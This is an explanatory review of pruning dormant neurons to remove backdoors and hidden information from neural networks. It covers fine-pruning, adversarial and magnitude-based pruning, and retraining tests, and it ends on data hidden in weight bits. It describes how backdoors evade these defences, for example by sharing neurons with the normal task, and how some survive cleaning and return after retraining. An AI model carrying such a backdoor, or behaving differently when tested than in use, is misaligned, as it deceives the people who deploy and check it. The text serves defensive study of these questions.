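# Pruning unused parts of a neural network to remove hidden information, and whether performance checks can confirm the removal

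## Idle components, hidden information and what a test can see

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained neural network, usually by setting them to zero. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s to make them smaller and reduce the computation they need. Security and AI safety researchers have since used pruning to remove hidden information, meaning data, knowledge or behaviour that ordinary test inputs never reveal, such as a memorised personal record or a planted tendency to misread a traffic sign whenever a sticky note is on it. If this information sits in parts that stay idle on ordinary data, deleting those parts should remove it, and a test afterwards can confirm that the network still does its job.

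Pruning unused parts of a network may miss hidden information stored in parts that are always active. Testing how well the network does its job is also a poor way to check whether the information is gone, for a reason that can be shown in a few lines of algebra.

### Neurons, weights and held-out data

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write the computation of layer $i$ as

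$$a_i = \phi_i(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the activations of the layer before, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases, and $\phi_i$ is the non-linear function. A common choice for $\phi_i$ is ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and returns any other input unchanged. A ReLU neuron therefore has a true off state, in which it passes nothing on.

During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce the error. The developer then tests the network on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that were not used in training, so that it cannot score well by memorising the answers. A buyer who did not train the network often has little else to judge it by. Liu and colleagues consider a customer of an outside training service who accepts any model with satisfactory held-out accuracy.

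Language models are larger networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternate between two kinds of layer. Feed-forward layers consist of neurons like those above. Attention layers consist of heads, each of which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Here, "component" means any part that one can delete, whether a single weight, a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

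### Spare capacity

Networks generally have more components than they use on any one input. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with 5,632 neurons in each feed-forward layer. On average, only 911 of these were active at a time. Adding a mild penalty on the size of activations during training reduced the average to below 30, so over 99% of activations were zero. The model trained with the penalty had a mean accuracy of 46.2% on seven reasoning tasks, compared with 46.4% for the model trained without it.

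These are averages over tokens, and a neuron that is off for one token may be on for the next. In the penalised model, the tokens that activated the most neurons often activated more than ten times as many in a layer as the average token did. Fragments of web addresses produced very little activity, while words like "formaldehyde" produced a lot. The result is good evidence that most neurons are unnecessary for any given token, but much weaker evidence that any particular neuron is never needed.

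Identifying idle neurons requires tracking them individually over a large body of text. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) did this for OPT, a family of language models that use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, computer code, legal documents, medical abstracts and other sources. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, over 70% of the neurons never activated on this text. The layers with many idle neurons were all in the first half of the network.

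Voita and colleagues offer two explanations and do not decide between them. The neurons may be unable to activate on any text, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample of 20 million tokens. The second explanation is plausible because the same model has 5,351 neurons that each detect only a handful of tokens, mostly variants of one word, and stay off for nearly everything else. If that word were missing from the sample, the neuron would look the same as a dead one.

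Spare capacity also leaves room for things that a network's owner did not ask for. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. A network with a backdoor still performs normally on clean inputs, which lack the trigger. Liu and colleagues infer that such networks must have spare learning capacity, since they learn a second behaviour without losing the first. In 2018 they proposed disabling backdoors by pruning the parts of the network that are dormant on clean inputs.

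### Dormancy as a number

"Dormant" needs a definition that works for different layers and different networks. The most useful one comes from reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron $i$, in a layer of $H$ neurons, the score

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

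Here $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}$ is the average over a set of inputs $D$. The top line is the neuron's mean absolute activation. The bottom line is the average of that quantity over the whole layer. A neuron is $\tau$-dormant if $s_i \leq \tau$, for a threshold $\tau$ that the researcher picks. Take a layer of four neurons with mean absolute activations of 6, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The layer average is 2, so the scores are 3, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and with $\tau = 0.1$ only the last neuron counts as dormant. (Sokar and colleagues describe the scores in a layer as summing to 1. By their formula they average 1.)

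The same ratio works for attention heads, with the size of a head's output replacing a neuron's activation. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared this measure with eleven others on 14 language models, and it ranked first on eight of the models. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1% of the original. However, they chose the heads separately for each input, so the result does not imply that 12% of heads could be removed permanently.

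The strict threshold is exactly zero, which suits ReLU. Many recent language models use smoother functions, as Cetin and colleagues note, and with these an activation can be tiny without ever being exactly zero. A positive threshold is then unavoidable, but a neuron whose average activation falls below it can still activate strongly on rare inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 50 on one input in 100,000 and zero on the rest, giving a mean activation of 0.0005. In a layer with an average of 1, this is far below any threshold in common use, even though the neuron may determine the answer on that one input.

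The definition also contains $D$, which matters more than the choice of threshold because a neuron is dormant only relative to some set of inputs. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found an example in Llama 2-7B, an open language model from Meta. Attention head 25 in layer 16 is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code from GitHub. When the researchers set the head's output to zero, the model predicted Wikipedia text about as well as before and code much worse. Someone who used only Wikipedia text to choose heads for deletion would have chosen this one, and testing the pruned model on more Wikipedia text would not have revealed the damage. Guo and colleagues report that many other heads behave similarly, though the conditions that make them active or dormant are mostly harder to interpret.

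Dormancy can also change with further training, even on the same data, though the evidence is mixed. In the game-playing networks of Sokar and colleagues, neurons that had gone dormant tended to stay dormant for the rest of training. But *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that in transformers, the architecture behind language models, a neuron that is dead on one batch of data can become active again later in training. This can happen even if the neuron's own weights stay the same, because its inputs change as the layers beneath it change. The second finding is more relevant to language models, and it means that a list of dormant neurons goes out of date when anyone retrains the model.

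### Why the test score cannot move

A network can be written as $f(x) = g(x, h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the output of one component and $g$ is the rest of the network. Pruning the component replaces $h(x)$ with zero, so the pruned network computes $g(x, 0)$. If the component outputs zero on every test input, then $g(x, 0)$ exactly equals $g(x, h(x))$ on those inputs. Pruning therefore changes none of the test outputs and no score computed from them.

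The argument holds regardless of what the component does on other inputs. The component could hold a backdoor, somebody's telephone number, the rules of a language missing from the test data, or nothing at all, and the score after pruning would be the same. A good score therefore confirms that the component was idle on the test data, which was the reason for choosing it, but provides no evidence about what the component contained.

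With a threshold above zero, the equality becomes approximate. Sokar and colleagues note that resetting dormant neurons leaves the network's output unchanged at $\tau = 0$ and changes it only slightly at small $\tau$. They also pruned neurons during training as each went dormant, and the game-playing network performed no worse. If a score does drop after pruning, something that mattered on the test data was removed, but the drop doesn't show whether pruning also removed content that those data never reach.

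So far the hidden content has been in the dormant component, but it can be elsewhere. Two very small networks show the difference. Each takes an ordinary input $x$ and a trigger input $t$, and is supposed to return $x$ unchanged. In all the test data, $x$ is positive and $t$ is 0.

The first network has two neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$$

When $t = 0$, the second neuron receives $-0.5$ and outputs zero, so $y = x$ and every test answer is right. When $t = 1$, the second neuron outputs 0.5 and the network shows its hidden behaviour, subtracting 5 from the correct answer. The second neuron's dormancy score on the test data is 0. Pruning deletes the neuron and leaves $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which ignores $t$.

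The second network has one neuron:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10t)$$

When $t = 0$ it also returns $x$ and scores perfectly. When $t = 1$ the trigger lowers the neuron's input by 10, so the output is zero for any $x$ below 10. The hidden behaviour switches off the neuron that produces the normal output. That neuron is active on every test input, and its dormancy score is 1 because it is the only neuron in its layer. A search for dormant neurons therefore finds none to delete.

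| Network | Output at x = 3, t = 0 (in the tests) | Output at x = 3, t = 1 (never in the tests) |
|---|---|---|
| First, before pruning | 3 | −2 |
| First, after pruning | 3 | 3 |
| Second, before pruning | 3 | 0 |
| Second, after pruning | 3 | 0 |

A tester with ordinary data sees only the middle column. It has the same value in every row, although pruning removed the hidden information from one network and had no effect on the other.

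The second network does have an idle part, the connection from $t$, which carries a zero throughout the tests. Deleting that weight would remove the behaviour, but only because the toy example gives the trigger its own input. A sticky note on a traffic sign reaches a classifier through the same pixels as the rest of the picture, and those pixels are never all idle. Liu and colleagues say that a backdoor could work as the second network does, by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. They add that a backdoor could also depend on how strongly a neuron fires, in which case the same neurons would be on with and without the trigger.

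### What a clean test record is worth

Even when a test can detect failures, a run without any only puts a probable upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a network fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and a tester draws $n$ inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1 - p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, which for small $p$ gives $p \approx 3/n$. So if $n$ tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. With $n = 10{,}000$ the limit is 0.03%, so a service that answers a million requests a day could pass every test and still fail 300 times a day.

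Medicine uses the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of clinical studies, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does not cause the effect, and recommends using $3/n$ as the upper limit on its rate instead. It also asks how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to tests of a pruned network, because a test that records only wrong answers to ordinary questions sets no upper limit on the rate of anything else.

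Language models handle far more queries in use than in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a model that responds safely throughout a small trial and then reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, rather than only counting failures. They then forecast what will happen at larger volumes from how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. The forecasts held up across as much as a thousandfold increase in queries.

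This improves on $3/n$, but both assume that the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that forecasts from an evaluation set can underestimate risk when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the set lacks. A backdoor is close to the worst case, because the attacker chooses the trigger and has good reason to pick one that ordinary test data do not contain. In the toy networks, $t$ is 0 in every test, so a billion tests would put a very tight limit on the failure rate at $t = 0$ but no limit on the rate at $t = 1$.

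### Three kinds of check

Researchers who prune a network to remove something can check the result in three ways, which differ in how much the tester must already know.

A performance check measures the pruned network on ordinary held-out data. It takes little compute and requires no knowledge of what might be hidden, but it gave the same value in every row of the table. It should be used to test whether pruning damaged the network's performance on its normal task.

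A behaviour test tries to elicit the unwanted behaviour with known or guessed triggers, or with questions about the knowledge that was supposed to be removed. For backdoors, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour. Setting $t = 1$ would distinguish the two toy networks, but the tester has to guess which inputs to try. In the unpruned first network, $t = 0.4$ has no effect because the second neuron stays off until $t$ exceeds 0.5, so a tester who stopped there would miss the intact backdoor.

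The retraining test is meant to detect suppression, where content no longer shows in the outputs but the weights still hold it. A behaviour test can miss this even when it uses the right trigger. Content has been removed only if the weights no longer hold it. Suppose someone "prunes" the first toy network by changing the 10 to 0 and leaving the rest of the neuron in place. The output is now correct for every value of $t$, but the network still computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$. The trigger detector has therefore survived, and a few training steps on triggered examples would be enough to reconnect it. The method that Sokar and colleagues use to recycle dormant neurons would destroy the detector, because it overwrites the incoming weights with fresh random values as well as setting the outgoing ones to zero.

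In a retraining test, the tester trains the cleaned network briefly and measures whether the content returns faster or more completely than it would if it had been removed. This requires a comparison, ideally with a similar network that never had the content and gets the same training. Without one, a quick return might only mean that the content is easy to learn. To choose the training examples, the tester also has to know roughly what was hidden. A slow return is evidence of removal only for the kind of retraining the tester tried.

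## Pruning idle neurons in backdoored classifiers

In 2018, Liu and colleagues developed the idea of deleting dormant neurons into a full defence against backdoors and tested it on three networks they had backdoored. Researchers still use it as a baseline for newer defences. It is designed for a customer of an outside training service who has some clean validation data that the service never saw, but doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it is.

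### The procedure

The three networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position in the input and outputs a map of where it responds. Liu and colleagues count each filter as one neuron. They prune only the last convolutional layer, because deletions there affect the network's behaviour more than deletions in earlier layers. The defender does the following:

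1. Run the network on the clean validation data and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure the accuracy of the pruned network on the validation data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, moving up the ranking, until accuracy falls below a threshold fixed in advance.

Liu and colleagues observed roughly three phases of pruning. The first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, so accuracy and attack success stay the same. The second removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so attack success falls while accuracy holds. The third removes neurons needed to classify clean inputs, so accuracy drops and the procedure ends.

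The defence depends on the neurons behind the backdoor ranking below those behind the normal task in average activation on clean data. Liu and colleagues had some evidence for this. When they plotted average activations in the face network, they found a distinct group of neurons that had low activations on clean images but were active on triggered ones.

### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

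The face network identified 1,283 people with 97.8% accuracy on clean images. Its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, and it classified anyone wearing them as a person the attacker chose. The speech network recognised the spoken digits 0 to 9 with 99% accuracy, and a certain noise pattern in the recording made it report the next digit up. The third network sorted traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings with 85% accuracy, and a sticky note on the sign made it choose one of the two wrong categories.

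Attack success means something different for the traffic signs. For faces and digits it is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer. The traffic-sign backdoor has no chosen answer, so Liu and colleagues use

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the two $A$s are the network's accuracy on signs with and without the note. Any mistake on a sign with a note counts towards the attacker's success, including a mistake that happens because the note covers part of the sign.

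Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then, the attack's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on spoken digits and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. They describe the pruned networks as "immune to backdoor attacks". This description is fair for the face network but too strong for the speech network, which still gave the attacker's answer on about one in eight triggered recordings.

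### Accuracy as a stopping rule

Attack success fell suddenly, but only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer had been deleted, depending on the network. Accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original value at that point.

A defender who had pruned 60% of the layer would therefore have seen good test accuracy while the backdoor still worked in all three networks. A defender who had pruned well past the point where attack success drops could have seen almost the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had planted the triggers and could measure attack success as well as accuracy. They note that a real defender does not know the backdoor and so cannot locate the drop.

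The 4% limit is therefore a stopping rule. The defender keeps deleting neurons as long as accuracy barely suffers, hoping to remove the backdoor before anything useful. When accuracy falls, she learns only that the pruning has reached neurons that the normal task needs. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, part of the backdoor's effect remained when pruning reached the limit.

The rule is still in use. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) includes the 2018 defence as a baseline for models that describe images or answer questions about them. It tries pruning levels from 10% to 95% and picks the highest one that keeps performance on clean inputs within 2.5% of the original.

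### Why fine-tuning skips dormant neurons

An obvious alternative to pruning is fine-tuning, which here means training the network a little further on clean data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, the design their speech network is based on, in under an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days. One might expect training only on correct examples to remove the backdoor gradually.

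The mathematics of training gives a reason why it may not. With incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and inputs $a$, a ReLU neuron outputs $h = \max(0, z)$, where $z = w \cdot a + b$. The next layer multiplies $h$ by an outgoing weight $v$ and adds it into a sum $u$. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the error $L$, meaning how much the error would change if the weight did. For this neuron the gradients are

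$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\mathbf{1}[z > 0]\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\,h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ equals 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron is off for every clean example, both gradients are zero every time. Fine-tuning on clean data then leaves its weights exactly as the attacker set them. If the neuron is only nearly dormant, the gradients are small and the weights hardly move.

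Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in a defense called fine-pruning. The defender prunes the dormant neurons, which fine-tuning can't change, and then fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. This second step may also weaken what remains of the backdoor. The table gives attack success under each option.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only (4% rule) | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
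|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-pruning did little harm to accuracy. The speech network lost 0.2 percentage points, the face network lost none, and the traffic-sign network gained 2.4. The remaining 28.8% on traffic signs means the network correctly classified about 62% of signs with a note, compared with 87% of signs without one. The note may cause some of that gap by hiding part of the sign. Testing the same images on a network that never had the backdoor would show how much.

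The results for digits and traffic signs fit the gradient argument well, but those for faces do not. Fine-tuning alone completely disabled the face backdoor, although the dormant neurons were visible in the activation plots. This may be because the argument covers only the dormant neuron's own weights. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, and if these stop passing on the pattern that the neuron responds to, the backdoor fails even though the neuron is intact. In that case the content would be partly suppressed rather than removed, and attack success can't distinguish suppression from removal.

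Liu and colleagues do not claim that their defense is guaranteed to work. Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from weights the attacker chose, and the attacker might find weights from which training on clean data never removes the backdoor. Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, because the defender is then training a new network from scratch, but the researchers leave open how much is needed.

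### When both behaviours use the same neurons

Pruning dormant neurons removes a backdoor only if the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs leave idle. Liu and colleagues found that a trainer who expects the defender to prune can produce a network in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same small set of neurons. The idle neurons that the defender then deletes have no role in classifying either kind of input.

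Pruning alone failed on these networks. In face recognition, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor weakened. In digit recognition, reducing attack success to the earlier 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. In traffic sign recognition, attack success stayed high even as accuracy fell.

Fine-pruning still helped, reducing attack success to 0% on faces, 0% on digits and 36.6% on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shared neurons being active on clean data, which lets gradients reach them and fine-tuning change them. If that fully explained the result, fine-tuning alone should have worked as well, but it left attack success at 52% on the digits. Pruning evidently contributed something even there, though it is not clear what.

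These backdoors came from a trainer who was deliberately evading the defence. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), found the same problem when the trainer made no attempt to evade it. The researchers trained neural networks to distinguish attacks from normal computer network traffic, using two public datasets of over two million traffic records each. The networks had five fully connected layers of 512 ReLU neurons, so every neuron received input from the whole layer before it. The trigger was a tiny irregularity in one field of the packet headers, which made the network classify an attack as harmless at least 99.8% of the time.

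Bachl and colleagues tried deleting the neurons with the lowest average activation from all layers, from only the last layer, and from only the first. Pruning did not remove the backdoor in any version, and too much of it reduced normal accuracy. The backdoor also remained when they checked for an error in their set-up by ranking neurons by how often they were on instead of how strongly, examining whether a training technique called dropout was responsible, and reversing the backdoor so that it made harmless traffic look like an attack.

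To find out why pruning failed, Bachl and colleagues computed the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. If the method worked as intended, correlations would be high for neurons pruned early and low for those pruned late, but they found no such pattern. Many neurons had intermediate correlations, from which they conclude that most neurons served both the backdoor and the normal task. The correlations alone don't quite establish this, since a neuron can respond to a trigger without influencing the answer. But because every pruning variant also failed, sharing is the most plausible explanation.

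Fine-tuning also did badly, since training a new network from scratch took less computation than fine-tuning the backdoor away. Of the many fine-pruning variants they tried, only pruning part of the first layer before fine-tuning gave a noticeable drop, mostly on one of the two datasets. They suspect this worked only because their trigger was so simple.

In the same study, deleting unused parts did work in one case, where Bachl and colleagues planted the backdoor in random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a single end point, or leaf, that holds the answer. They deleted the leaves that clean validation data reached least often. On one dataset, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, and accuracy stayed above 99% with 90% of the leaves removed. Each input reaches only one leaf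 per tree, so unused leaves are separate from the ones that handle clean data, whereas neurons in a fully connected network are not separated in this way.

On the other dataset, about 30% of the backdoor's success remained after pruning. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to ordinary traffic that happened to contain the irregularity they used as a trigger. The dataset had 965 such records, compared with 7 in the one where pruning succeeded. Some clean records therefore reached leaves that the backdoor used, so pruning unused leaves left those in place.

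Later measurements suggest that sharing is common in image classifiers too. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) deleted filters one at a time from networks backdoored in six different ways. They measured how much each deletion raised the error on clean images and how much harder it made it to get the attacker's answer on triggered ones. Some filters mattered only for the normal task, some only for the backdoor and some for neither. Others, which they call hybrid filters, mattered for both. Deleting hybrid filters lowers accuracy, so a defender who keeps them to preserve accuracy also keeps some of the backdoor.

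### Ranking neurons by sensitivity

If dormancy is an unreliable guide, a defender needs some other sign that a neuron belongs to a backdoor, and has to find it without the trigger. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) use sensitivity to small changes in the weights. They scale the incoming weights of neuron $k$ by $1 + \delta_k$ and its bias by $1 + \xi_k$, so that its output becomes

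$$h_k = \sigma\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k \cdot a + (1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. They then search for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$, all between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, that most increase the network's error on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors under this treatment than a clean network did. The errors also had a pattern, in that most of the misclassified images went to the attacker's target class, although none of them contained the trigger.

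Wu and Wang explain this by dormancy. A backdoor neuron is close to zero on clean inputs, but the right change to its weights can switch it on. Suppose a clean image gives a neuron a weighted input of 1.0 and the neuron's bias is −1.2, so the sum is −0.2 and the neuron is off. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the search can raise the input to 1.4 and shrink the bias to −0.72, which makes the sum 0.68 and turns the neuron on. The method is therefore best at finding neurons that are just below the firing threshold. It would miss a trigger detector that receives exactly zero on clean data, like the one in the toy network, because scaling a zero input does nothing and that detector's bias of −0.5 stays negative after a 40% change.

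To decide what to delete, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and choose the masks to minimise

$$\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\, (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $L$ is the error on clean data, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's factor. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards accuracy under the worst perturbation. The method sets $\alpha$ to 0.2 and deletes every neuron whose final mask value is below 0.2, without fine-tuning afterwards.

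The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and six attacks. The defender had 500 clean images, 1% of the training set. Attack success averaged about 98% before any defence, 21% after fine-pruning and 1% after adversarial neuron pruning. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points with fine-pruning and by 1.5 with adversarial neuron pruning. Fine-pruning's results varied widely between attacks. It cut the success rate to 0.3% for one attack but only to 65% for another, which blends a faint pattern into the whole image.

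Wu and Wang also removed the perturbation term by setting $\alpha$ to 1, which optimised the masks for clean accuracy alone. Attack success then stayed high throughout the optimisation, and no masks came close to zero. Clean accuracy alone is not enough to guide the removal of a backdoor or to detect one.

Their tuning experiments show the same result numerically. They varied the size of the perturbations and the number of steps in the search for the worst perturbation when testing against the blended-pattern attack.

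| Search steps | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Attack success, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Attack success, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.62% | 65.19% | 93.44% | 0.46% |
| 2 | 93.07% | 13.40% | 94.07% | 1.30% |
| 5 | 92.95% | 1.06% | 93.57% | 5.30% |
| 10 | 92.72% | 0.90% | 94.28% | 31.34% |

The eight accuracies are within 1.6 points of each other, while attack success ranges from under 1% to 65%. A defender who picked the most accurate network would have chosen the one at the bottom right, where the backdoor still worked on almost a third of triggered images. More searching helped when the perturbations were small and hurt when they were large, so there is no simple rule to follow either. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a known attack and reusing the settings on unknown ones, which is sensible but assumes the unknown attack resembles the known one.

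### Ranking neurons by size

Li and colleagues look at the size of a filter's weights. Training usually includes weight decay, which mildly shrinks any weight that isn't helping, so in an ordinary network the large filters tend to be the important ones. A filter that serves a backdoor needs extra weight for that purpose, so it will be larger than its contribution to the normal task would justify, whether or not it is dormant on clean data. Most of the backdoor filters that Li and colleagues measured were oversized in this way.

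The central step of their method again gives each filter a mask $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and minimises

$$L(m) + \lambda \sum_j m_j \lVert \theta_j \rVert$$

where $L(m)$ is the error of the masked network on clean data, $\lVert\theta_j\rVert$ is the size of filter $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping a filter costs an amount proportional to its size, so a filter survives only if it reduces the error on clean data by enough to pay for itself. A large filter that works mainly for the backdoor does not.

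This was enough for the older attacks, but some newer ones produce small backdoor filters that look merely redundant. For these, Li and colleagues first train a copy of the network to do worse on clean data. This shrinks the filters for the normal task faster than the backdoor filters, which then stand out. They also identify the filters that are critical for clean accuracy and protect them from deletion.

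They compared the methods against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The defender again had 1% of the training data.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | ImageNet subset: accuracy | ImageNet subset: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 84.39% | 60.23% | 80.79% | 88.63% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 89.95% | 14.31% | 82.98% | 16.43% |
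| Magnitude-based pruning | 92.23% | 4.03% | 88.68% | 4.10% |

Fine-pruning did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in Wu and Wang's, partly because Li and colleagues included harder attacks. But even against the simplest attack, a fixed patch in the image, it left a 25% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, compared with 5% in Wu and Wang's tests. Both teams used the same network design and the same share of clean data. Results for these defences seem to depend heavily on how researchers set them up, and each team had an interest in making its own new method compare favourably.

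The results of adversarial neuron pruning also vary more than its average suggests. It held attack success below 10% against seven of the ten CIFAR-10 attacks, but left it at 77% against one that manipulates the network's internal features. Magnitude-based pruning left attack success at 20% against another attack. Adversarial neuron pruning was also less effective when the attacker had poisoned few images. Against a backdoor that shifts every class to the next one, it left attack success at 44% with 250 poisoned images and under 1% with 2,500. Clean accuracy after pruning was about 92% in both cases.

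### Where these defences stand now

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that fine-pruning is the third most common baseline. They also found that researchers mostly test defences on easy problems. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They ran 16 defences themselves, and only one stopped the attacks on full ImageNet without ruining accuracy. That defence screens the data before training begins, so it can't help someone who has bought a trained network. The 16 did not include fine-pruning or adversarial neuron pruning, so the evidence on those two is indirect, but nothing in it suggests that success on CIFAR-10 carries over to full ImageNet.

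In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) report that newer fine-tuning methods generally beat pruning methods, whose results they call inconsistent and often brittle across attacks. They still see a use for pruning when clean data are scarce, because fine-tuning then gets worse faster than pruning does. Most components serve both the normal task and the backdoor, so their method leaves those alone. For the rest, it learns two opposite masks. One deletes the suspected backdoor components, and the other keeps them and deletes components of the normal task. If the backdoor still works under the second mask, the method has found the right components. This is a better check than accuracy, but the defender has to run it on artificial triggers made from clean images, which may not resemble the real trigger.

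*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the older methods. The researchers applied fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning to three kinds of attack on each of three image datasets, with 5% of the training data available for the repair. Both methods brought average attack success below 10% in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. Plain fine-tuning never brought it below 10% against one of the attacks, so pruning does seem to help.

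Fine-pruning does much better in these figures than in those of Li and colleagues, and one reason may be how Song and colleagues chose the pruning level. They tried a range of levels, discarded those that left attack success above 10%, and took the most accurate of the rest. Measuring attack success requires the trigger. A good pruning level existed in every case, but a defender who has only clean data would have to guess which one it was.

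Song and colleagues were mainly interested in accuracy, and found that damage even to the normal task may not show in an overall score. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, adversarial neuron pruning lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points in the fixed-patch case, but accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. Because the 100 classes are equally common, that loss lowers the overall figure by only 0.52 points. Gains in other classes can completely offset a loss, as in another case where fine-pruning raised overall accuracy by 5.17 points while one class lost almost 10. A performance check should therefore report every class separately, even when its only purpose is to show that pruning did no harm.

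A backdoor may remain in a network's weights even when attack success is low. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained cleaned image classifiers for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. In networks cleaned by adversarial neuron pruning, attack success rose from very low back to about 82% on average. It stayed low in networks that got the same training but had never had a backdoor, so the trigger being easy to learn doesn't explain the quick return. Some of the backdoor must have survived in the weights that pruning left alone. This is not very surprising, since the method deleted only 233 of a network's 4,810 neurons in one of Wu and Wang's typical runs.

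One kind of cleaning did hold up in the retraining test. Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger, and attack success stayed low after retraining. They present this as evidence that lasting removal is possible rather than as a practical defence, because the defender must already know the trigger.

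## Data stored in weights the model does not need

A backdoor is a behaviour, so it must be part of the function the network computes. A network's file can also hold information unrelated to that function, such as a document or a program written into the least significant digits of the weights. Hiding data inside other data is called steganography. Security researchers worry about it in neural networks because people download trained models from public repositories, and a model file has room for a lot of malicious software. No test input can reveal this data, because whoever hid it reads it from the file, not from the network's outputs.

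### High-order and low-order bits

Many networks store each weight as 32 bits. Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *GrayShield*, describe the layout: one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. An ordinary non-zero weight has the value

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{2^{23}}\right)$$

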